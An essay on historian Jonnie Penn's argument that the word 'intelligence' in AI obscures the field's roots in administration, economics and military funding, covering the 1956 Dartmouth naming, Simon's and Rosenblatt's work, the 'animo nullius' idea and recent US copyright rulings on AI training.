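# Jonnie Penn's critique of the word "intelligence" in artificial intelligence

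## Who Jonnie Penn is and what the argument says

Jonnie Penn is a historian of information technology at the University of Cambridge who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) came to look like a science of the mind. In the 1950s, a small group of researchers in the United States began writing programs that proved theorems and building machines that sorted images. Some of them called this work "artificial intelligence", while others preferred different names. In *Animo nullius*, Penn (2023) argues that the choice of name mattered because people who hear the word "intelligence" think of brains and minds, and easily overlook the administrative theory, economics, corporate computing and military money that also shaped the field. His argument is thus about framing, the choice of words and comparisons that makes some features of a subject prominent and others easy to miss.

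### Career and writings

Penn's 2020 Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence*, covers the early careers of the researchers Herbert Simon, Frank Rosenblatt, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, between about 1952 and 1961. Penn looked for continuities with the past, whereas conventional accounts present the four as founders who broke with it. He argued that describing computers as minds helped make it normal for institutions to use mathematics to organise social behaviour.

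The University of Cambridge hosted a seminar called "Histories of AI: A Genealogy of Power" from May 2020 to December 2021, with funding from the Mellon Foundation. The university's *Co-Organisers* page lists the literary scholar Sarah Dillon and the historian of physics Richard Staley as its leaders and Penn as one of four co-organisers, but Penn's profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center credits him with leading it. The six then edited a volume of the journal BJHS Themes, *Histories of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which contains an introduction and fourteen articles, including "Animo nullius".

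Penn is now an Associate Teaching Professor at Cambridge, where he co-directs the master's degree in AI Ethics and Society. He is also a Senior Fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a Faculty Associate at the Berkman Klein Center. He has begun a project on how climate instability affects the supply chains behind AI.

The writings that bear on the argument are these:

- 26 November 2018: "AI thinks like a corporation—and that's worrying", an essay in *The Economist*.
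- 2020: "Inventing Intelligence", the dissertation.
- December 2021: "Algorithmic Silence: A Call to Decomputerize", in the *Journal of Social Computing*, on deliberately keeping algorithms out of some decisions.
- 2023: "Animo nullius", the main source for the argument about the word.
- 2023: *Histories of artificial intelligence*, by Ali, Dick and colleagues, the introduction to the seminar's collection, with Penn among its six authors.
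- 18 March 2024: *The Next Tech Backlash Will Be About Hygiene*, an essay in *Time* on limiting everyday exposure to AI.
- 30 December 2024: "Beware the Intention Economy", with Yaqub Chaudhary, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, on a possible market in people's intentions.

### What "genealogy of power" means

The word "genealogy" in the seminar's title refers to a way of writing history that the French philosopher Michel Foucault described. Someone writing an ordinary history of AI assumes that there is a thing called AI and looks for its beginning, usually at Dartmouth College in 1956 or in Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. A genealogist in Foucault's sense doubts that the thing has one beginning or a fixed essence, and expects to find that people assembled it piece by piece from unrelated materials. Ali and colleagues therefore ask within which histories it makes sense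 to put so many political, technical and intellectual systems under one name, rather than where AI began. The words "of power" indicate that they are also interested in who gains control or authority along the way.

The grouping needs some explanation. Ali and colleagues observe that programs that manipulate symbols, the databases of "if–then" rules that engineers called expert systems, and present-day machine learning appear to have very little in common. They find the connection in management, military planning and industry.

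The collection's Soviet material is probably the clearest example of the method. Official Marxist philosophy in the Soviet Union ruled out strong claims that machines might reach human intelligence. From the 1970s, as the sociologist Olessia Kirtchik recounts in the collection, the researcher and former general Dmitry Pospelov redefined "AI" as a kind of control system for complex, loosely specified problems, and a research community formed around that definition. In the United States, similar work was mostly called "human–computer interaction". The boundary of "AI" was therefore historically contingent, meaning that it resulted from particular circumstances and choices and could have been different. The Soviet case is better evidence for this than a thought experiment, because the boundary there actually was different.

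Four themes ran through the seminar. "Hidden labour" is the human work, such as labelling data, that AI systems need and their makers rarely acknowledge. "Encoded behaviour" and "disingenuous rhetoric" concern the gap between how people describe or sell these systems and how they work in use. "Cognitive injustice" concerns definitions of intelligence that narrow what counts as knowledge, particularly for marginalised groups. On this theme, the University of Cambridge's *Rationale* for the seminar goes back to Aristotle, who defended the subjugation of women and of ethnic groups by claiming that only men of good birth had the natural ability to reason. Penn's argument about the word fits most closely under disingenuous rhetoric, though the organisers' suspicion of "intelligence" clearly extends to uses of the idea before and beyond computing.

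Ali and colleagues also propose a longer timescale, treating the "Information Age", from the 1950s onward, as a late part of a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s. They report that their contributors stressed managerial techniques more often than the editors had expected. I would not give that frequency much weight, since the papers came together through a seminar with "power" in its title. Aaron Mendon-Plasek's article also seems to count against the emphasis on management, because it describes researchers of the early 1950s who valued learning machines because they might surprise people and come up with new categories.

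### The early field in brief

McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, a summer workshop held in 1956. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer (proposal quoted in AI Newsletter, 2006). The field took its name from the workshop, but the workshop was less impressive as a scientific event. Penn, following the historian Ronald Kline, notes that some participants dropped out or left after a day and that the topics sprawled.

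Five researchers matter most in Penn's account. Herbert Simon came to computing from the study of administration and later won a Nobel prize for work on how economic organisations make decisions. He designed the Logic Theory Machine with Allen Newell and the programmer J. Clifford Shaw at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close military ties. The program proved thirty-eight theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, coined the term "artificial intelligence". Marvin Minsky, who had written a dissertation on brain models at Princeton, founded the Artificial Intelligence Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with McCarthy in 1958. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, stood apart from the others and called AI researchers his "loyal opposition".

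The Logic Theory Machine is a standard example of symbolic AI, which represents problems as symbols and solves them by applying rules. Its designers wrote logical statements as strings of symbols and gave the program a set of permitted steps. The program then searched for a chain of these steps connecting a theorem with the axioms.

Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from examples instead. Smithsonian Magazine describes the first machine, the Mark I, as a room-sized apparatus with 400 light sensors for perceiving and sorting images. In simplified form, a perceptron multiplies each incoming signal by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the machine gives one answer, such as "square", and otherwise the other, "circle". After a wrong answer, it changes the weights to move the total towards the correct side of the threshold, so nobody has to write down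 what makes a shape a square. Today's neural networks are far larger and more complex, but they also learn by adjusting weights. Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind".

Many histories of AI follow the rivalry between these two approaches. Penn finds this focus distracting, because both camps believed that mathematics could capture complex mental processes and that the digital computer was the right tool for doing so. His argument therefore applies to present systems, which descend from the perceptron, as well as to symbolic AI.

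### The argument in four claims

Penn presents all this as a history and does not number the steps. Reconstructed as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. "Intelligence" was one name among several. Simon and Newell, for example, preferred "complex information processing".
2. The early methods drew heavily on administration, economics and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large operations. Simon reused his own theory of decisions in organisations, and Rosenblatt borrowed from Friedrich Hayek's economics.
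3. The prestige of the name has served institutions, from research groups in search of patrons in the 1950s to technology companies since the 2010s.
4. So treating AI mainly as a science of mind is a decision, and it hides those origins.

The conclusion stays close to Penn's own words. "Animo nullius" ends by telling historians that to characterise AI as primarily a science of the mind, rather than of operations and administration, is "a decision, and one that neglects the breadth of AI's origins". The word "primarily" matters because Penn states the point more strongly in some places than in others. The abstract traces elements of AI's theoretical origins "to capitalism, not neurophysiology", while elsewhere the article says that AI's theory built on capitalist practice more substantially than on the study of the brain. The conclusion needs only the comparative claim, which also fits the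 seminar's genealogical method better, since replacing the brain with capitalism as the one true origin would still be telling an origin story.

The rival names are weak evidence by themselves, since researchers might have picked among them for convenience and left nothing out. The borrowings from administration and economics are stronger evidence, because they show that the rejected descriptions had something real to describe. The benefit to institutions is not strictly necessary for the conclusion, since a misleading emphasis would mislead even if nobody profited from it. But the benefit helps explain why the emphasis lasted and why anyone outside the history of science should care.

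The weakest step in the argument is probably the inference from a method's origins to its subject matter. Charles Darwin took an important idea from Thomas Malthus's political economy, yet evolutionary biology is still about organisms. A defender of the usual description can likewise accept that Simon's tools came from the study of organisations and maintain that he used them to study thinking. Penn would have to reply that the borrowed assumptions stayed in the work, so that the programs modelled an administrator's idea of thinking. Checking this would require examining particular programs, because the history of the name doesn't show what they modelled.

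Penn also marks some of the account as conjecture. Penn uses the words "I speculate" when explaining why researchers stayed vague about their brain metaphors after 1960, and calls the closing parallels between colonialism and the present data economy "conjectural".

### What the argument leaves open about ability

Penn's history supports the claim that the label "intelligence" is contingent and, less directly, the claim that it conceals interests. Neither claim implies anything about whether AI systems lack ability.

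A system's capability, meaning what it can be shown to do, does not depend on its name. The Logic Theory Machine, for example, proved thirty-eight theorems. Simon and Newell described their results as "complex information processing", while other people called the program artificial intelligence.

A company can use flattering language to draw attention away from its commercial aims and still sell a product that works. Someone who believed in a system's powers only because its makers called it intelligent would lose that reason after learning the history of the word, but would not gain a reason to believe the opposite. Anyone who had tested the system would still have the test results as evidence.

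Penn's later work assumes that AI tools are quite capable. According to the University of Cambridge, Penn and Chaudhary warn in their paper on the intention economy that developers are already building AI tools to infer, forecast and ultimately manipulate human plans. The warning would make little sense if the tools could not do these things, or at least come close.

One passage in Penn's co-written work does concern what AI systems can do. Ali and colleagues write that ChatGPT and AI-made art are "better understood as forms of pastiche" than as generative. This is a judgement about originality, so it needs evidence about whether the texts, images or proofs these systems produce contain anything their sources did not. They make the remark in passing in their introduction and do not report testing it this way. Someone could reject the remark because of newer systems' results and still accept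 all of Penn's account of how the field got its name.

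## How the field came to be called artificial intelligence

John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" after editing a book that disappointed him. He and Claude Shannon were collecting papers for *Automata Studies* (1956), an automaton being an abstract machine that follows fixed rules. McCarthy wanted to use the word "intelligence" to describe the subject, but Shannon refused because he thought anything other than automata was "too flashy". *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) reprints the account from Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, a history based largely on interviews with the founders. Most of the papers that arrived were about the mathematics of automata, and McCarthy was more interested in language and games. He felt he had learned his lesson, so he used "artificial intelligence" in the Dartmouth proposal and argued for it again at the workshop.

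Some of the guests disliked the name "artificial intelligence". Margaret Boden's history of cognitive science lists the other candidates as cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and complex information processing. Two years later, people were still arguing about what to call the wider profession. Penn found letters in a new computing journal that proposed "computer science", "comptology" and "synnoetics", the last from the Greek for "science of the mind". Penn is right that "intelligence" was one of several names considered.

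Historians agree on most of these events but differ over what they mean. Penn, drawing on Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), treats Shannon's refusal as a sign that established researchers distrusted the younger generation's mind-as-computer metaphors, which describe computation in words for mental abilities. Boden describes the same episode as a disagreement about what kind of paper a title attracts. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, thinks the Dartmouth meeting was useful mainly because it separated the new field from related efforts. Artzi looked for something "nefarious" in the choice of name and found only ordinary academic marketing.

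McCarthy did want to study things that automata theory left out, which counts somewhat against seeing the name as decoration. But he also chose the phrase for the people it would attract, over the objection of a more senior colleague who found such phrases showy. That is enough to support Penn's point about framing, which doesn't depend on McCarthy having acted in bad faith. Penn also faults McCorduck and Boden for obscuring AI's roots in administration and industry, but both describe the dispute over the name in some detail.

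### How "learning" lost its quotation marks

Penn finds a similar change in the punctuation. In the early 1950s Marvin Minsky put machine "learning" in scare quotes, to warn readers not to take the word literally. Kathleen and Andrew Booth apologised in their 1953 textbook, *Automatic Digital Calculators*, for applying the word "memory" to computers. By the late 1950s the quotation marks around "learning" had gone, and Penn argues that a comparison had become a vaguely literal description without anyone showing that it was literally true.

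In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) finds that researchers on pattern recognition were increasingly using the term "machine learning" by 1953. The paper uses three examples of early thinking about programs that learn, including the Booths' textbook and the British physicist Donald MacKay. In 1949, MacKay described his comparisons between an imagined learning device and human beings as "purely metaphorical". Two years later he wrote "artefact" instead of "machine" because he thought "machine" would prejudice readers against the possibility of a creative device.

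The quotation marks around "intelligence" also lasted longer. Minsky still used them in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where he wrote that there was no generally accepted theory of "intelligence".

Writers may have dropped the quotation marks simply because a borrowed word no longer needs them once it has a technical meaning, as "memory" does in computing. This explanation fits "learning" less well, because Minsky wrote in the same paper that too many notions were attached to the word to justify defining it precisely. Writers had mostly dropped the marks before anyone agreed on a definition, which favours Penn's reading.

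Herbert Simon and Allen Newell resisted the term "artificial intelligence" for a few years. They gave their 1956 paper *The Logic Theory Machine* the subtitle "A Complex Information Processing System". According to Penn, they objected to the newer term because their own results at RAND had supported the more abstract theories of Minsky and McCarthy. By the late 1950s they were using "AI", "heuristic programming" and "complex information processing" interchangeably. Penn finds "no clear reason" for this except that "AI" had caught on at MIT and elsewhere.

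Penn describes this as a dispute about credit. It doesn't show that Simon and Newell thought "intelligence" claimed too much for their program, and in the 1956 paper they had already likened its methods to human problem solving. Penn speculates that the rapid spread of computers then fixed the vocabulary before scholars could refine it. The United States had 243 working machines in 1955, 5,400 in 1960 and 75,000 in 1970. This growth might explain why a name stuck, but it would have fixed "complex information processing" just as firmly if more people had used that term.

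### From the office to the logic program

The case that AI borrowed its methods from administration is strongest for Simon. His book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) treats an organisation as a chain of decisions. Each person decides what to do by reasoning from things they take as given, which Simon called decision premises. A purchasing clerk, for example, might take as given that the warehouse should hold 100 boxes of paper and that it now holds 80, and so order 20. Someone else decides whether the firm needs that much paper, so the clerk can act sensibly while knowing very little.

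Means–ends analysis is a way of getting from a goal to something one can do now. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that usually removes it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a smaller goal. Suppose that a clerk in Leeds has an unsigned contract and needs to get a signed one to London:

1. The clerk notes two differences. The contract has no signature, and it is in the wrong city. The clerk starts with the signature.
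2. The director can sign it, but only upstairs. Getting the contract upstairs becomes a smaller goal.
3. The clerk carries the contract upstairs and the director signs it.
4. The clerk compares again. Only the city is wrong now, and a courier can fix that.

The clerk never had to consider everything one could do with a contract. Penn argues that Simon, Newell and Shaw reused decision premises and means–ends analysis for the same purpose, to limit how much of the world's complexity their program had to handle.

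In the Logic Theory Machine, the premises were the axioms and permitted steps. The program was not designed to assess whether the axioms were true or a theorem was worth proving. It could also work backwards from B, the statement to be proved, by looking for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then trying to prove A. As Minsky describes the basic version, the program added each new problem it could not solve immediately to the end of a list and went through the list in order.

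Penn's claim about means–ends analysis needs some qualification. Working backwards through smaller goals is a loose form of it, but Minsky credits the full method, which uses a table to match differences to actions, to the General Problem Solver, a later program by the same three designers. In Minsky's example, the program has to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It first swaps the two halves, because S is on the wrong side. Then, because the goal has "or" in place of "implies", it applies a rule that turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Finally, it swaps P and Q.

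Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe three experiments that show how much the Logic Theory Machine depended on its premises. They first gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in the book's order and let it reuse each theorem it proved. In this run it proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. They then erased the proved theorems and asked it to prove one of the later ones, Theorem 2.12. The program failed, although it had earlier found a proof in about ten seconds. When they restored one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

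A clerk with the wrong premises and a student who had missed a lesson would both get stuck much as the program did. Newell and colleagues preferred the comparison with the student and counted the effect of the hint as evidence that the program resembled a person solving problems. The experiments can't really show which comparison is better, because almost anything that reasons from stored results would do worse after losing them.

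The objection that Simon and Newell were studying people is strongest here. They published these results in a psychology journal, as a theory of human thought, and named a study of chess players as a forerunner. They claimed that a program could describe the steps a person takes to solve a problem, whatever the brain does physically, and wrote that they were not comparing computers with brains. In 1958 they still had little evidence that a program could do this. They had built theirs to prove theorems, had not fitted it to human data, and left detailed comparison with human behavior to future experiments.

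Penn can accept most of this, having described the program as "a model of human behaviour, not of biology", but adds that its designers saw that behaviour through symbolic logic and post-war American ideas about administration. The best support for this is a lecture that Simon and Newell gave to operations researchers in 1957. They proposed Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, as the profession's patron saint, for his work on manufacturing as well as computing, and called the economist Adam Smith the true inventor of the computer. So within about a year they presented their work to psychologists as psychology and to operations researchers as the next advance in operations research. Penn is therefore right that the classification was a choice, though the lecture gives no reason to think that operations research was the true description.

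Another historian, Mamo, takes a similar view in *Post-Industrial Engineering* (2011), which argues that AI grew out of attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations. Mamo set out to find links between computing and organisation theory, so he was likely to find some, but his dissertation predates Penn's by nine years.

The evidence here supports "administration" better than "capitalism". Penn writes that *Administrative Behavior* assumed an organisation with one unchanging motive, profit. But Penn also quotes Simon's belief that decision making in large organisations had stayed the same for "at least four thousand years", which suggests Simon thought he was describing something much older than capitalism.

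### Rosenblatt, Hayek and the nervous system

Penn's account of Frank Rosenblatt is less convincing. Penn says Rosenblatt took the idea of decentralised markets from Hayek's economics and used it to explain the mind. Rosenblatt does say in *The Perceptron* (1958) that the most suggestive earlier work was by Hayek and the psychologist Donald Hebb. But he used Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the nervous system classifies sensations, and he listed Hayek among theorists "directly concerned with the biological nervous system".

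The assumptions Rosenblatt took from this work are about nerve cells: their connections are largely random at birth, activity changes those connections, and similar stimuli come to excite the same cells. The closest thing to a market is a version of the perceptron in which active cells gain strength at the expense of inactive ones. Rosenblatt describes these cells as competing for "metabolic materials".

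The perceptron still resembles Hayek's economics. Hayek thought that prices could coordinate many people who each knew only a little, with nobody in charge, and a perceptron likewise spreads what it has learned over many connections. Hayek may well have carried the idea from one subject to the other. Even so, Rosenblatt demonstrably borrowed from Hayek's psychology, and Penn's wording needs a further argument to connect that borrowing to economics.

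The perceptron also grew out of earlier work on the nervous system. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as on-off units that could carry out logical operations. Rosenblatt thought that models in this tradition failed to match real nervous systems and that refining them would not help, so he used probability theory instead of logic. He took from Hebb the idea that learning consists of changes in the connections between cells. Nagy (2011), a former student, listed Hayek as one of Rosenblatt's many influences, most of whom were researchers on the brain or on brain-like machines.

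The work of the historian Matthew Jones gives Penn a better argument. Jones treats the perceptron as an example of a kind of statistics that looks for functions that fit the data, without requiring them to match a law of nature. Someone could accept all of Rosenblatt's neural influences and still say that the machine worked by fitting data. That would be a good reason to doubt that the word "perceptron" explains how the machine worked, but it has little to do with capitalism.

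### McCarthy, Minsky and the 1961 survey

*Inventing Intelligence* points to teaching and automatic coding as influences on McCarthy. Automatic coding was the 1950s effort to make computers translate convenient instructions into the elementary steps the hardware needed. McCarthy first tried programming in 1955 and was soon teaching it to professors. His programming language LISP allowed a procedure to call itself, which suited programs that had to treat each part of a problem as a new problem. These influences reveal little about what AI was a science of, since a coding technique carries few assumptions about thought. But McCarthy believed he was studying the mind, and he wrote in his diaries that AI would settle the main problems of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, "in a scientific way".

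Minsky drew on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", he tried to bring the young field together and divided its problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Penn argues in the dissertation that the paper "simultaneously consolidated and obscured" AI's ties to management science, economics, cybernetics and the military, and that it set the research agenda for the next two decades.

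It is easy to see what Minsky consolidated, but "obscured" is only partly fair. He cites the cyberneticians Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby, refers to *The Sensory Order* and names his military sponsors on the first page. Administration also appears, at least in his vocabulary. He calls the choice of which subproblem to tackle, and by which method, an "administrative problem". One of his solutions gives each problem a fixed amount of time or effort to be divided among its subproblems, much as a department divides its budget. He also describes low-level routines as carrying out "the dictates of their superiors".

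But where Minsky explains means–ends analysis, he credits only the General Problem Solver. A student who learned the method from this passage would have had no reason to connect it with *Administrative Behavior*. Most of the forgetting probably happened this way, as later researchers cited the latest program and left out where its designers had found the idea.

The paper fits less well with Penn's emphasis on neural metaphors. In 1961 Minsky, who did most to define AI, was using the term to separate the field from brain models. He left out most work on neural networks, and thought this "not too serious" an omission because research on "artificial intelligence" had little concern for the hardware, "neuronal or otherwise". He expected these "allegedly brain-like" networks never to compete in problem-solving power, a forecast that today's neural networks have proved wrong. Rosenblatt (1962)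 called the paper an "entertaining statement" of his opponents' views.

Minsky used "intelligence" to mean little more than "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". In this sense the word describes behaviour and our reaction to it, and doesn't require a basis in brain science. Penn's finding that Simon ignored neurophysiology therefore doesn't show that "intelligence" was the wrong word for what Simon's programs did. The administrative origins of Simon's methods also don't make the program's proofs less valid.

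Penn could reply that the argument is about how historians classify and remember the field. This answers the objection about origins almost completely, because historians can reasonably consider where a field's methods came from when deciding which history it belongs to. It answers the point about behaviour less well, because most of Penn's evidence against calling AI a science of the mind is that the field owed little to the study of the brain. Psychology is also a science of the mind, and Newell and colleagues offered a psychological theory while disclaiming any comparison with brains. A historian could reasonably classify their program under the sciences of mind, but would have to explain why its designers also presented it as operations research. Penn's classification fits Simon's work about as well as the usual one does, but it fits Rosenblatt's work badly.

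## Whose interests the word has served

Penn's third claim is that the prestige of the word "intelligence" has served institutions. For the 1950s to the 1980s, this requires both that companies, foundations and the military paid for the research and that the word helped persuade them to do so. Penn has plenty of evidence that they paid, but there is much less evidence that the word persuaded them, and some of Penn's own material suggests that it didn't.

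### Who paid for the early research

The Rockefeller Foundation funded the Dartmouth workshop despite its officials' doubts. In 1955 McCarthy approached Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's natural sciences division. Penn recounts that Weaver sent him to Robert Morison, the head of biological and medical research, but privately told Morison he was "very doubtful that the RF ought to do anything about this". Morison thought mathematical theories of the brain were still "pre-Newtonian". He urged the organisers to invite psychologists, if only to keep the group from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work". He approved $7,500 of the $13,500 they had requested and called the grant a "modest gamble".

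Morison judged the proposal as brain theory, so its mental language probably affected him, but it seems to have made him more cautious. He and Weaver had already funded the research that led to the book *Cybernetics*, so they didn't need the word "intelligence" to take an interest in this kind of work. Penn attributes the grant partly to the foundation's desire for academics to help promote American dominance over the Soviet Union. That may be why it backed contentious research at all.

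IBM's support probably mattered more, because neither Dartmouth nor Stanford, which McCarthy had just left, owned a computer that could store a program. IBM was paying for a new Computation Center at MIT, with 18,000 square feet and a staff of twenty-five. MIT opened it to twenty-five other colleges and universities in New England, and McCarthy became Dartmouth's representative. He met Nathaniel Rochester through this role, and Rochester invited him to spend the summer of 1955 at IBM. McCarthy moved to the centre full-time in 1957. The Artificial Intelligence Project that he and Minsky started a year later had two programmers, a secretary and six graduate students.

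In return, McCarthy had to "sell the idea" of computing to other academics. He promoted programming, which he said would become as basic to a scientific education as calculus. IBM wanted more people to use computers, and McCarthy's teaching helped with that whatever he called his research. Rochester said he had won over IBM's management to automatic coding by presenting it as a patriotic act during the Korean War. Penn writes that post-war IBM "sought only outputs from AI, not its brand", which comes close to conceding that the word did little for IBM in this period.

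Of the twenty or so core participants at Dartmouth, Penn counts twelve affiliated with MIT, seven with IBM, three with Bell Laboratories and two with RAND, so some presumably had more than one affiliation. Their employers paid their salaries while they attended. MIT was one of the largest defence contractors outside industry.

RAND is the clearest case of an institution that funded the work without calling it "artificial intelligence". It had perhaps the largest computing facility in the world, and Simon, Newell and Shaw designed the Logic Theory Machine there under the name "complex information processing". Ray Solomonoff, another Dartmouth participant, said the program had solved "the demo to sponsor problem", meaning that it gave funders something to look at. Rosenblatt, who opposed the AI researchers, also kept receiving military grants. This shows only that funders didn't insist on the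 term "artificial intelligence", because he still compared his machine with the human mind, and such metaphors may have helped him.

Military funding later went mostly to a few people and institutions. Penn cites James Fleck, who attributed the lasting influence of McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell to their monopoly on US military funding after 1963. Until the early 1970s, MIT and Stanford received essentially all the AI grants from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Between 1970 and 1980 those two and the Stanford Research Institute received over 70 percent. In 1983 the US government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar programme to stay competitive in defence technology. Neither programme had "intelligence" in its name. The historian Colin Garvey describes the Japanese project as free of military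 influence and corporate profit motives.

This concentration could explain how the word spread, since a few well-funded laboratories trained many of the field's researchers. In that case, the money helped spread the word, rather than being attracted by it. Penn's speculation mostly points the same way, since he suggests patronage was one reason researchers stayed vague about their metaphors. The history of cybernetics also fits. Its researchers freely used mind metaphors, comparing animals with machines, but according to the historian Andrew Pickering they still lacked a base in the universities, so they could not formally train students or grant degrees.

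To show that the word itself won funding, a historian would have to compare proposals that used it with similar ones that did not. Penn doesn't make this comparison, and says historians still need to separate the influence of commercial money after 1960 from that of military money.

### How animo nullius works

Penn argues that, beginning in the 2010s, large technology companies also benefited from vagueness about minds and machines. Penn coined the term "animo nullius", or "no persons' mind", for the way they use this vagueness. The term is modelled on terra nullius, "land that belongs to no one", an idea European empires used in taking land from the people who lived there. Penn's paper "Animo nullius" opens with a remark by Dehatkadons, a traditional chief of the Onondaga, that if people could discover inhabited land, he could cross the Atlantic and "discover" England.

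Animo nullius has three steps:

1. A company describes its software in words for mental abilities, such as "intelligence" and "learning". These words give the product the authority of a long scientific search for the nature of mind.
2. Because of this authority, copying what other people have written looks like learning or discovery.
3. The company sells access to the result. It now privately controls something that it made from common knowledge, which is what Penn means by enclosure.

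Suppose volunteers have spent ten years answering questions about broken washing machines on a public forum. A company copies their answers, trains a model on them and charges for its advice. If the company says that it copied the forum, the volunteers may well ask for credit or a share of the money. Their claim seems weaker if the company says that its AI has learned to repair washing machines, because the advice then looks like the AI's own and their answers look like a textbook it studied.

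The comparison with enclosure is not exact. Villagers could not graze their animals on a common once a landlord had fenced it off, but the volunteers can still use their forum. They lose something only indirectly, for example if visitors go to the model instead and the forum falls out of use. Many of the texts that companies copy were also never common property. A novelist who objects to the copying of a novel is defending private property. Ali and colleagues partly anticipate this problem when they write that people first imagined the internet as a commons, but that it created "a stockpile for centralized control" over creative work.

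Penn relies on Yarden Katz, who argued in 2017 that "AI" had become a confused label for several things, including "big data" and "deep learning", that all used expensive computing power to analyse huge, centralised collections of data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out this computing power as "the cloud", and after the financial crisis of 2007–8 they sought a share of the technology budgets of hospitals, universities and governments. Penn follows Katz in treating "AI" as a euphemism for this business. Katz's argument, as Penn reports it, doesn't show that hospitals signed contracts because of the word, though a company would have an obvious reason to prefer selling "artificial intelligence" to selling rented servers. The evidence for the 1950s has much the same gap.

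For the third step, Penn uses Kean Birch's distinction between commodities and assets. The seller of a commodity, such as a coat, has no say in how the buyer uses it, whereas the owner of an asset, such as music or data, can keep control over how customers use it and charge for copies and derivatives. Birch calls an economy built on this control "rentiership", and adds that owners have to keep managing an asset for it to hold its value. Penn thinks that AI's scientific prestige is part of this upkeep, and says that OpenAI's valuation rises and falls with how people perceive that prestige. The last claim is plausible, but Penn gives no figures for it.

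### The colonial parallels

Penn's three conjectural parallels between colonialism and the data economy are these:

- **States and companies want the same things.** European empires used military force to back merchants and colonial corporations, as Sven Beckert describes in a history of the cotton trade. States now enforce the property and control rights that make data and models valuable.
- **States let companies govern themselves.** The Massachusetts Bay Company largely ran its own colony, on land where MIT researchers would later develop AI. Penn admits that this parallel is in tension with the first.
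- **Gifts create dependence.** Colonists gave Indigenous peoples presents, favours and symbols of office to start trade relations, which over time turned into subjugation. Penn connects this with existing worries that technology companies capture the institutions they support.

Penn also concedes, again drawing on Birch, that terra nullius was about who owned the land, whereas contract law matters more than property law for intangible assets such as machine-learning models. A company can control what customers do with its model through the terms they accept, without a story about discovery. That story could still help it justify using the texts that go into a model, because other people often own the copyright in them. The parallel is more useful for thinking about training data than about the finished product.

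A larger difference, which Penn doesn't discuss in this passage, is that colonised peoples lost their homes and often their lives, while an author whose book a company has copied still has the book. This limits how much we can learn about the copying from the history of colonialism, though it doesn't make the copying fair.

### Human learning in the copyright cases

Copyright is a good test of the second step, because a company that has copied books must justify the copying to a judge. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A defendant does better on the first factor if the use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new instead of replacing the original.

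Penn wrote when there was very little case law on AI training, and used the example of *Silverman v. OpenAI*, which Sarah Silverman, Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey filed in July 2023. They argued that a language model's output depends "entirely and uniquely" on its training material. In August, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's abilities were "a legitimate scientific advancement" in a field that seeks to "simulate human reasoning and inference". Penn saw animo nullius in this reply, because a company accused of copying was appealing to the science of mind. Penn predicted that both sides in such disputes would "look to history for adjudication", and worried that judges would take machine "learning" for a product of natural science.

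The filing shows OpenAI making this appeal, although the company also wrote that the plaintiffs themselves acknowledged the scientific advance. It can't show whether such appeals persuade judges, and later rulings are better evidence of that.

The comparison with human learning did influence the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Three authors had sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. They made the comparison first, arguing that training a model on books was like using them to teach a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid such training. Judge William Alsup accepted the likeness but drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that authors can't charge people each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He called the training "quintessentially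 transformative" and compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer".

Alsup used a similar comparison on market harm. The authors warned that Claude would produce an explosion of competing works, and he replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. This part of the ruling depends heavily on the comparison, but his finding that the training was transformative has other support, because the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and copyright does not protect methods or general principles of writing. The comparison did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated books for a permanent library, which Alsup refused to treat as fair use.

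Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". He wrote that one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time, and that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" that. Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs in the Silverman case, was suing Meta with twelve other authors.

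Chhabria also rejected the comparison on the first factor, where this helped Meta. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, so the training had the same purpose as the book. Chhabria replied that a model predicts a missing word and adjusts itself based on whether it was right, billions or trillions of times, which is "not how a human reads a book". He found Meta's use highly transformative. Meta won because the authors had presented no evidence that its models would flood the market for their books, but Chhabria warned that such training would be illegal in many circumstances.

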